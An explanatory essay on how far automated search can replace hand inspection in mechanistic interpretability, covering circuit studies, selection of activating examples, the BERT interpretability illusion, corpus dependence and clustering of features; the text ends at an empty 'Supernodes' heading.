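# Automating mechanistic interpretability: how far automated search can replace inspecting cases by hand

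## How researchers interpret a model by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. The developers of a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows and mostly do not know them. A researcher picks out one part of the network, works out what makes it respond and what its response changes, and then tries to explain how several such parts together produce a behaviour.

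For most of the field's history, researchers interpreted models by reading examples one at a time. Since about 2022, programs and then language models have taken over some of the reading. How much they can take over depends on what the work involves, which is easiest to see where people still do all of it.

### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still like it because it is small and open. The model passes the tokens through twelve layers. Each contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately.

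A neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer. For every token it outputs one number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to that token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If artificially raising the activation also pushes the model's output towards blue things, and lowering it pushes the output away from them, we can reasonably conclude that the neuron stands for blue.

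Few neurons respond to only one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the researchers' own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A common hypothesis, still unproven for large models, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

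If that is right, researchers should look for a direction in the model's activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. They call a direction a feature if it seems to stand for one concept. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. Twenty-seven neurons contribute noticeably to it, and no single neuron resembles it, so someone studying only individual neurons would have missed it.

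The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one token, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each f is the strength of that direction on this token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so only a few f's are above zero for any one token. On a token of Arabic text, for example, the f for the Arabic-script direction is above zero and nearly all the others are zero.

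Attention layers contain attention heads. Each head copies information from some earlier tokens to the current one, and researchers can plot how much it draws on ("attends to") each earlier token. In a sentence about Mary and John, a head might copy "Mary" to the position where the model predicts the next word. Neurons, features, heads and whole MLP layers all count as components.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular task. Barez and colleagues give the example of repeated text, where a model should predict C after the sequence A B C A B. One attention head marks each position with the token that came before it, and a later head uses those marks to find the token that followed the earlier B.

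To learn whether a component affects the model's answer or is merely active at the time, researchers use activation patching, which replaces the component's output with its output on another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If patching a component's output from the Italian prompt into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about which country is meant. The experiment doesn't test for information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

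### The five steps of a circuit study

Sharkey and colleagues divide the usual search for a circuit into five steps. The standard worked example is the study of GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the right answer is a single token and therefore easy to score.

To define a task, researchers first choose something the model can do, collect inputs on which it succeeds, and decide how to measure success. Wang and colleagues chose sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They generated the sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

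The next step is decomposition, choosing what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues treated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as the parts and did not analyze its MLP layers. This restriction mattered, because the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

The researchers then looked for the heads that belong to the circuit, a step called localisation. They made a second version of every sentence with three unrelated names in it and patched activations from that version into the original, one head at a time. Their variant of patching changed only the direct route from a head to a chosen target, which excluded effects that passed through other heads. When the target was the model's output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them made the right name more likely, and two made it less likely. The researchers then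 made the three helpful heads the target and worked backwards to find the heads that fed into them.

The fourth step is to work out what each important head does by repeatedly describing and testing its behavior. The three helpful heads attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads "name mover heads" and repeated the process for the heads that feed into them, some of which steer the name movers away from "John". They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes and a short algorithm: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

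Sharkey and colleagues call this loop "less formulaic" than the steps before it. Researchers rely on intuition to make guesses and design a custom experiment to test each one. Papers tend to present only the final description, so anyone who wants to automate the loop has few written examples of failed guesses and how researchers discovered they were wrong.

Last comes the validation of the whole circuit, for which Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

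- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does.
- Completeness: the circuit contains all the components that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

To run a circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average taken over sentences with unrelated names. (Setting those outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the usual average.) The criteria catch different mistakes. Minimality is needed because the entire model is a perfectly faithful circuit for anything it does. Wang and colleagues also found "backup" heads, which do not normally move the right name to the output but start doing so when the regular name movers are disabled. A circuit without the backups can look faithful and still give a wrong prediction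 of what happens when part of it is damaged, so the criteria also include completeness.

Their own circuit did well on these criteria but failed the most demanding tests, which seems to be normal. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### Reading the cases of one feature

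Much of the work of describing a model's components is case inspection, in which a person reads individual examples, with their context and activations, to work out what a component does.

A researcher opens a feature she knows nothing about. Her software lists the top-activating examples, the passages in a large body of text where the feature activates most strongly. They include "the rent is two months overdue", "an overdue library book" and "a stack of overdue invoices". Her first guess is that the feature detects the word "overdue".

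She then looks at examples with about half the activation and finds "she still hasn't paid the March instalment" and "the train was due at nine and it is now ten". Neither contains the word, so she widens her guess to things that are late. Near the bottom of the range she finds "our late grandfather", which may be part of the meaning or just noise.

The researcher then tests the feature on sentences she writes herself. It responds strongly to "He was to hand in the report on Monday, and on Thursday he had not begun", which describes lateness without using the word "late". It barely responds to "The late Mr Harris left two sons", which uses the word in another sense. It also responds strongly to "The bill is due tomorrow", which she did not expect because nothing is late. She revises her description of what the feature responds to: "deadlines, especially ones that have passed". She would still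 want to know how the feature affects the model's output.

Reading weaker examples matters because the top examples alone can make a feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues report that Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. That share is 98% where the activation is high and 25% where the feature is barely active.

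### Search and judgement

Some of this work is search, meaning that researchers look through many items for those that meet a known criterion. Localisation is search once they have fixed the sentences, the measure and the parts. They patch each head and keep the ones where patching lowers the score for "Mary". Collecting top-activating examples is also search. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an artificial agent to find circuits, divides the work in the same way. People choose the behaviour and the parts once for each study, and the agent then searches iteratively over tens of thousands of connections. The agent does not interpret what the components compute.

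The rest is judgement. Somebody has to choose the criterion in the first place, and somebody has to notice when it is wrong.

Bricken and colleagues ran into the second problem with a feature for DNA sequences. To test it, they wrote a formula that scores how much a string looks like DNA, meaning a run of the letters A, T, C and G, and compared the scores with the feature's activations. When they read a sample of the cases where the two disagreed, in all but two the feature was indicating DNA that the formula had missed, for instance because of the space in "TGG AGT". A feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its formula. The researchers believe this was mostly because the formula was too broad and also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. A program that ranked features by these scores would have rated both features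 too low, and it took a person reading the text to attribute the disagreements to the formulas.

A similar problem arises in Wang and colleagues' study, where two of the heads they found work against the right answer. A procedure that selects for better performance will tend to leave such heads out. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a known weakness of circuit-finding algorithms.

Some tasks that rely on a researcher's judgement can be turned into search problems. For example, one language model can write a description of a feature, and another can try to predict the feature's activations from that description. A program can then search for the descriptions that give the most accurate predictions. Researchers must still judge whether predictive accuracy is a good measure of a description, and I expect most disputes about automated interpretability to eventually be about this kind of question.

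### Why scale forces automation

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement, so one of them scored how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which was which. He read examples from across the whole range of activation. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The work was slow, and he covered only 162 features and neurons. The model's single layer had 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied held 4,096 features. The largest dictionary they trained on that layer held 131,072.

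Inspecting every feature by hand is infeasible for larger models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At five minutes a feature, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 650 years to read it. A full account of a model would require a dictionary for every layer.

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues accepted that programs could already do some of the steps usefully, including localisation and writing descriptions. But they concluded that fully automating the pipelines of the time "would not yield satisfactory explanations of model behavior". They noted that programs for finding circuits generally don't do the later steps, such as identifying what each component does, though they pointed to one attempt to automate a whole pipeline. Their main objection was to the pipelines themselves. People define the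 tasks, and a circuit that fits a task on average can fit individual sentences badly. Researchers had also picked tasks that were easy to study, and attempts on arbitrary ones had gone less well. The dictionaries were poor too. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

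Later work has tested this verdict, mostly by trying to automate the missing steps. For example, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that selects candidate features and repeatedly refines its explanations of them. If this succeeds, it would answer the complaint that programs can only search, but it would not fix a dictionary that leaves out much of what the model computes.

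## Selecting examples by activation

Before a person or a model can describe a feature, a program has to choose which passages to show them. In the "overdue" example, the researcher formed her first guess from the top of her software's list and corrected it by scrolling down. A language model that writes descriptions usually can't look further down the list. It sees a few dozen passages at most, and if those are unrepresentative, its description of the feature will probably be wrong even if it fits those passages.

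A simple algorithm selects a component's examples from a corpus. It runs the model over the corpus, records the component's activation on every token and divides the text into passages. It then gives each passage a single score, ranks the passages by score and outputs a small set. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did this with 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each to the explainer, the language model that writes the descriptions.

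### One number per passage

Write a(x, t) for the component's activation on token t of passage x, which has T tokens. The program can summarise the passage by its maximum or its mean:

s(x) = max over t of a(x, t)

s(x) = [a(x, 1) + a(x, 2) + … + a(x, T)] / T

Ranking passages by maximum activation can give the opposite order from ranking them by mean activation. Suppose passage A has 32 tokens, with an activation of 9 on one token and zero on the rest. Its maximum is 9 and its mean is 0.28. Passage B has an activation of 1 on every token, so its maximum and mean are both 1. A ranks higher by maximum, but B ranks higher by mean. The mean also depends on length. If A had 128 tokens and still only one activation of 9, its mean would fall to 0.07.

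A passage's maximum activation suits features that respond to a particular word or phrase, and *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating descriptions, ranks passages by it. The mean suits properties that run through a whole text. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, averages each feature's activation within each of two contrasting stories about the same subject and looks for features whose averages differ. Researchers also choose between the maximum and the mean when they rank features by how much they change between two models.

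Passage length matters too, because a token's activation can depend on everything before it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut their examples down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Many features no longer activated on their own shortened examples.

### Selection rules

Call a passage active if s(x) > 0, and let N be the number of active passages. The common rules are:

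- Top-k: take the k passages with the highest s(x).
- Random active examples: draw n active passages, giving each the same chance n/N.
- Stratified sampling: sort the active passages by s(x), cut the list into q groups of N/q passages each, and draw m from every group, for q × m in total. With q = 10 the groups are deciles.
- Non-activating contrasts: draw passages with s(x) = 0.
- Near misses: draw passages with s(x) = 0 that closely resemble the active ones.

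Many pipelines mix or modify these. FADE draws 15 passages at random from the top 1,000, so that a few outliers cannot determine the description. Tian and colleagues take the top ten and sample five more, favoring higher activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which studies neurons in image models, also compares each activation with the neuron's median. Even a neuron with no clear preference has a top ten, but a top activation only slightly above the median is a sign that the neuron may have no clear preference.

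### A feature for formal endings

Selecting only the strongest activations can misrepresent a feature. In an invented example, a feature is active on 10,000 of the 1,000,000 passages in a corpus. The 300 passages that activate it most strongly concern the termination of contracts. The remaining 9,700 concern other formal endings, such as the dissolution of a parliament or the annulment of a marriage.

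A researcher who asks for the top 20 passages gets 20 about contracts. She writes the label "termination of contracts", which fits all 20 but only 3% of the active passages. She would have to read down to rank 301 to find a passage about anything else.

Now suppose she draws five passages from each decile. Each decile holds 1,000 passages, and all 300 contract passages are in the highest one, where they make up 30%. She should expect about 1.5 of her 50 passages to be about contracts (5 × 0.3). The rest are about parliaments, marriages and so on, so she can no longer defend the description "contracts".

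Fifty random active passages would also contain 1.5 about contracts on average (50 × 0.03), because deciles contain equal numbers of passages and so every active passage has the same chance of selection under both rules. Sampling by decile only makes the result depend less on luck, lowering the chance of seeing no contracts from about 22% to about 17%.

That chance is a weakness of both rules. A researcher who happens to see no contracts will describe the feature as "formal endings" and never learn what activates it most strongly. This could matter, because a stronger activation adds more of the feature's direction to what the rest of the model receives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by showing the explainer up to ten top examples along with five from each quartile. For the invented feature, that would give about 11 passages on contracts and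 19 on other endings.

### How much the rule matters in practice

Paulo and colleagues compared three of the rules on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They tested each description by having a second language model use it to tell active passages from inactive ones. The active test passages came in equal numbers from all ten deciles. On this test 0.5 is chance, and the median scores were:

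| Examples shown to the explainer | Whole passages | Marked tokens | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random active | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Top | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The "marked tokens" column shows a version of the test in which the second model judges whether the right words are highlighted. For the last column, a small model measures how similar the description is to each passage. Random and stratified sampling score almost equally, as the arithmetic above suggests. Top examples do slightly worse on two tests and slightly better on the third.

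Individual features varied more than these medians show. For one feature, the top examples led to a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature was also active on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description that included these scored 0.93 on whole passages, compared with 0.74 for the description based on top examples. For another feature, the top examples worked better. They led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while random examples led to a vague sentence about words near prepositions that scored 0.54. The food description did well on test passages at every activation strength, so the weaker examples were apparently also about food, and the explainer failed to identify the pattern.

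Descriptions based on top-activating examples were generally better at rejecting inactive passages but worse at recognising weakly active ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that this weakness would go unnoticed if the test passages were also top-activating examples.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) has this problem. It compares descriptions based on five of a neuron's top 20 examples with descriptions based on five random examples from a set of 23,000 image-text pairs. Descriptions based on the top examples scored higher, 0.240 against 0.149 for neurons that respond to text and 0.160 against 0.140 for those that respond to images. But the test used five other examples from the same top 20. "Termination of contracts" would score very well on such a test, so the result is weak evidence about which rule gives the more accurate description of a neuron as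 a whole.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked descriptions from Paulo and colleagues' software by hand. They found that a feature's strongest examples often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of its activations, look different and much noisier. They rejected 19 of 50 descriptions, seven of them for being too broad or too narrow. They blame the reliance on top examples. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the same features with a different selection rule.

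### Passages on which the feature is inactive

Active passages alone cannot show that a description is too broad. In the invented example, "endings" and "events" both fit all 10,000 active passages. The explainer needs inactive passages to rule these descriptions out, so *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it ten inactive documents along with ten active ones.

However, random inactive passages are a weak contrast. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of a corpus, so a random inactive passage will usually be about something unrelated. Ten of them might include a recipe and a football report, which would rule out "events" as an explanation but not "endings". If the feature is inactive on informal endings, such as a couple breaking up, the explainer can't tell from these passages. Paulo and colleagues note the same problem with single words. Random passages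 rarely contain the word, so they can't show whether a feature responds to it everywhere or only in certain contexts.

Near misses are more informative. A program can find them by looking for a feature whose dictionary direction is close to that of the feature under study, then collecting passages where this neighbour is active and the feature under study is not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 such passages per feature as its harder test.

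Another way to get examples is to have a language model write them. Tian and colleagues gave a model 15 examples that activated a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

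To test whether the language model had simply written poor imitations, people who did not know where each text came from compared 62 of the failed texts with the real examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from those examples, compared with 83% of genuine active passages. So about 6% of these apparently well-understood features miss many of the texts they ought to respond to. This percentage may well be different for features in general, since Tian and colleagues had to drop almost 80% of their initial sample for being too rare or for failing on shortened text.

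A near miss can mean either that the description is too broad or that the description is reasonable but the feature detects the concept unreliably. Reading passages that activate the feature won't show which is true, and someone who plans to use the feature as an alarm for harmful requests, for example, needs to know.

### The BERT illusion

All of these rules draw examples from a corpus, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about the choice of corpus. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It places a marker at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the marker's 768 activations in the final layer as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of these activations a neuron. Because the summary already covers the whole sentence, they did not need to take a maximum or mean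 over its tokens.

They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources:

| Source | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| A random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Online novels | 198,085 |

For each neuron, they ranked the sentences from each source by activation and read the top ten. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering dataset reported historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Each list on its own would have supported a confident description of the neuron.

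To see how general this was, two annotators read each list without knowing whether it was a top ten or ten random sentences. Some of the top-ten lists were for neurons, and others were for random directions, which nobody had any reason to think meant anything. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, 82% of the random directions' lists, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Since they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, finding one is not good evidence that a neuron has a meaning. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

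Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. BERT gives similar summaries to similar sentences, and the four sources occupy regions of the space of summaries separate enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its summary. The furthest sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be near neighbours and to share features unrelated to that direction. Similarly, the ten easternmost villages in Portugal will share a landscape and a way of speaking, as will the ten easternmost in Poland, because the villages on each list are close together, not because "east" means either landscape.

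The researchers tested this by comparing each top sentence's distances to the other top sentences with its distances to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for lists in which annotators had found a pattern (a score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the other lists). Annotators also contributed to the illusion. Some found about 0.5 patterns per direction, while one found 1.6.

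Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some directions do have a consistent meaning. They divided the sentences into fifths by activation and counted common words in each fifth. For 27% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word's frequency in the novels rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, which is also far more than expected by chance. This evidence came from the whole range of activation and from several corpora. They advised testing every interpretation on more than one dataset.

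### Corpus dependence since then

Sparse autoencoder features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so there is always a top ten to interpret. A sparse feature is zero on nearly all text, so on the wrong corpus it will often give no examples. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 features in one dictionary were never active in 10 million tokens of web text. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the dictionary's training data, 1% were never active.

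With k fixed, a larger corpus also makes the top examples more extreme. If the corpus in the invented example were a hundredth of the size, the feature would be active on about 100 passages, three of them about contracts. The top 20 would then contain three contracts and 17 other endings, and the researcher would get the description right. But rare features may not appear often enough in a small corpus for anyone to describe them.

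The most careful recent measurements come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They described and scored the same features repeatedly in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one choice at a time. To measure the consistency of the scores they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

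It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time and about 0 if a feature's repeated scores are no more alike than the scores of different features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. For the test with whole passages, the results were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Which ten of the top 100 passages the explainer saw (five draws) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The corpus (four corpora) | 0.15 | 0.41 |
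| The wording of the description (three paraphrases) | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its score, but drawing a different set of ten passages from the same top 100 changed the scores almost completely. Some of the instability across corpora is expected, because a feature for program code should score badly on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

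This is compatible with Paulo and colleagues' finding that the corpus barely mattered (a median of 0.74 with their web text and 0.76 with the Pile), because averages can stay steady while individual features change rank. For Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues' mean score on the whole-passage test stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. A selection pipeline can therefore be good enough for comparing two large sets of features but unreliable for the particular feature someone wants to study. However, van der Ben and colleagues' corpora had only 320,000 tokens each, and only 143 of the 258 Pythia features active on their Pile sample had at least ten active passages, so larger corpora might give steadier scores.

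### What a person has to choose

A program can choose some settings by trial and error, without human judgement. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* varied its threshold relative to the median from 4 to 12, and its main measure stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, using 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median score from 0.71 to 0.74, and using 60 raised it no further.

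The corpus determines which uses of a feature anyone can discover. A researcher studying how a chatbot represents harmful requests needs a corpus that contains such requests, and an encyclopedia will have few. The choice between maximum and mean activation also depends on whether the researcher is looking for a word or for the tone of a whole document. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the corpus, its size and domain, the selection rule and the number of independent draws.

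The choice of strata also depends on the question. Groups with equal numbers of passages show what a feature usually responds to, while bands of equal width include more of the passages that activate it strongly. Suppose activations of the formal-endings feature run from 0 to 10 and the contract passages are the ones above 6. If the researcher divides the range into ten bands of equal width and draws five passages from each, 20 of her 50 passages will concern contracts, compared with an average of 1.5 if she uses groups with equal numbers of passages. Similarly, if cats activate the cat-and-car neuron more strongly than cars do, some selection rules will show only cats.

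A program could try every rule for selecting examples and keep the one whose descriptions score best. But it would have to score them on test passages, and somebody has to decide how to select those too. If the test passages came from the 20 with the highest activations, the description "termination of contracts" would score best.

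## Grouping examples, features and components

Once a program has selected fifty passages, the explainer has to find what they have in common, but sometimes they share nothing. If a neuron activates for both cats and cars, no useful description covers all its passages, so a person would sort them into two groups and describe each separately. Researchers also sort features into families, and when they study a circuit, they group the components that seem to do the same job. Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted 26 attention heads into seven classes.

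A program that groups examples, features or components needs a definition of "similar", which people sorting by eye can leave unstated. That definition often determines which groups the program finds.

### Clustering the examples of one neuron

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, automated the sorting of passages. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run the model on web text cut into excerpts of 512 tokens, and take 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest mean activation.
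2. Use a sentence-embedding model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers, so that excerpts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then divide the excerpts into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each excerpt to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its excerpts.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the activating words marked, and ask it for a short description.

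To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the chance that the neuron activates more strongly on one of these texts than on a random text, so a score of 0.5 means the description is useless.

For neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. GPT-Explain, an OpenAI method from 2023 that writes one description per neuron, scored 0.64. But taking the best of five attempts raises the score of any method, and Kopf and colleagues ran two controls that reveal by how much:

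| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Even descriptions of other neurons score as well as GPT-Explain's if only the best of five counts. It is fairer to compare 0.85 with 0.68, and the improvement is still clear. However, the average PRISM description scored about the same as GPT-Explain's single one. If a neuron had five meanings, all five descriptions should score well. The low average suggests that many clusters don't match anything the neuron responds to, or that the descriptions miss what the excerpts share.

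PRISM did worse on sparse autoencoder features. Its best descriptions scored 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for Gemma 2, no better than another method that gives one description per feature (0.57 and 0.58). This may be because PRISM averages activations over whole texts, both when it selects excerpts and when it scores descriptions, while a sparse feature may be active on only one or two of 512 tokens.

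PRISM makes five clusters even for a neuron with only one meaning. To detect such neurons, Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the descriptions of the five clusters are. For one neuron, nearly every description mentioned units of time. For another, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For six features, one of the researchers also labelled the clusters without seeing PRISM's descriptions and rated how varied each feature was. These ratings agreed well with the automatic measure, though six features are too few to prove much.

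### The silhouette score

The usual way to check a set of clusters is the silhouette score. For one example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, then s = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means the example is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. Averaging over all examples gives a score for the whole clustering.

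A high score only means that the clusters are tight according to the chosen distance. The model may not use anything like that distance. Suppose that a feature activates on passive verbs, and that a researcher has six of its passages:

- "the onions were chopped" and "the sauce was left to cool"
- "a car was stolen" and "two men were arrested"
- "the minister was dismissed" and "the bill was defeated"

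She uses an embedding that mostly captures topic. In it, the two passages on each line are 0.2 apart and passages on different lines are 0.5 apart, so every passage has a silhouette score of 0.6. She concludes that the feature has three meanings: cooking, crime and politics.

Now suppose she uses a distance that compares only the forms of the verbs, and all six passages are 0.1 apart. The same three clusters have a = b = 0.1 and a score of 0, so she concludes that the feature has one meaning, although the feature itself hasn't changed. She could find out which conclusion is right by testing "she chopped the onions", which is about cooking but has no passive verb. The feature is inactive on that sentence, which supports the second conclusion.

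Spelling causes the same problem. Words that begin with "un-" can appear in texts on any subject, so a topic embedding will scatter them across clusters. The explainer might still detect the shared prefix if the activating words are marked, but it would have to do so separately in each cluster, and some clusters might contain only a few such words.

The silhouette score also cannot be used to justify leaving the examples in a single group, because b depends on the nearest other cluster and is undefined when there is only one cluster.

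### Clustering examples by their causes

A program can compare what made the component activate in each passage, instead of what the passages are about. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) do this for transcoder features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

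The program draws 100 passages from the whole range of a feature's activation. For each passage, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly to the activation. The similarity of two passages with lists A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two passages is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of their lists. If each passage has three contributors and they share two, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of similar passages and leaves out the rest, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

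For one feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, the program found a cluster whose contributors included features for dashes and for expressions like "first-in-first-out". Passages like these could be about anything, so a topic embedding would probably have separated them. Another cluster came from anatomical texts, where the feature often activated on words such as "and", "our" and "in". These words don't explain much by themselves, but the passages belong together because the feature helps the model produce the name of a body part next, such as "knee" after "flexion in".

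Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that clustering by meaning ignores causes, but they do not compare the two kinds of clustering directly. Instead, they compare their complete method with one that shows the explainer top examples from the same text. In layer 21, texts written from their method's descriptions activated the features more reliably, scoring 0.56 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, their method also hides irrelevant words from the explainer, so the improvement may not come from the clustering.

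Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method still has a setting for how similar passages must be to share a cluster. With a loose setting, a feature for colour words had a single cluster. With a stricter one, the program separated passages mentioning white clothes from those mentioning black or green bags and boxes, and left out a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. They think the single cluster is clearer here, although they normally use the stricter setting.

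### Feature families and feature splitting

Researchers face the same choice when they group the features themselves. A program can group features in at least three ways:

- By direction: two features are similar if their dictionary directions have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- By co-occurrence: two features are similar if they tend to be active on the same tokens or in the same passages.
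- By description: a language model reads the descriptions and groups them, or a program clusters their embeddings.

The same data can be grouped in different ways, as feature splitting shows. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a feature from the smaller dictionary often becomes several. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

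A simplified calculation explains why training produces such splits. Let u, v and w be perpendicular directions of length 1, where u stands for base64, v for letters and w for digits. Suppose the model's activations are

x = u + 0.5v on a letter

x = u + 0.5w on a digit

If the dictionary has only one feature, its best direction lies halfway between the two x's, and the reconstruction loses 10% of the squared length of x. With two features, the dictionary can have a direction for each x, and the reconstruction then loses nothing.

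It could also reconstruct the input without error using three features, u, v and w. A person would probably prefer these, because "base64" would remain a separate concept. But training also penalises the total size of the features' activations. The penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for writing x as a sum of u and v, but only √1.25, or about 1.12, for using a single feature pointing along x. So training favours one feature for base64 letters and another for base64 digits.

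The cosine similarity of these two features is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so a program that compares directions will put them in one family. But no token in this example is both a letter and a digit, so the features are never active on the same token. A program that counts co-occurrence by token will find no connection between them, while one that counts by passage will find them together almost every time.

Features have no single correct grouping because they split as the dictionary grows. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and nothing in the model marks 512 or 4,096 as the right number. She should treat Bricken and colleagues' three features as one if she wants to know whether the model recognises base64, but she may need them separately, and perhaps a larger dictionary that splits them further, to learn how it predicts the next character.

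Grouping by description adds the explainer's mistakes to this problem. Kopf and colleagues clustered 300 of their descriptions for GPT-2 XL into 50 groups and had a language model name each group. Some groups are easy to understand, such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs", but one about technology and specifications also contains the description "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances". Such groups can help researchers browse a long list of features, but similar wording is weak evidence that two features do similar things in the model.

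### Supernodes

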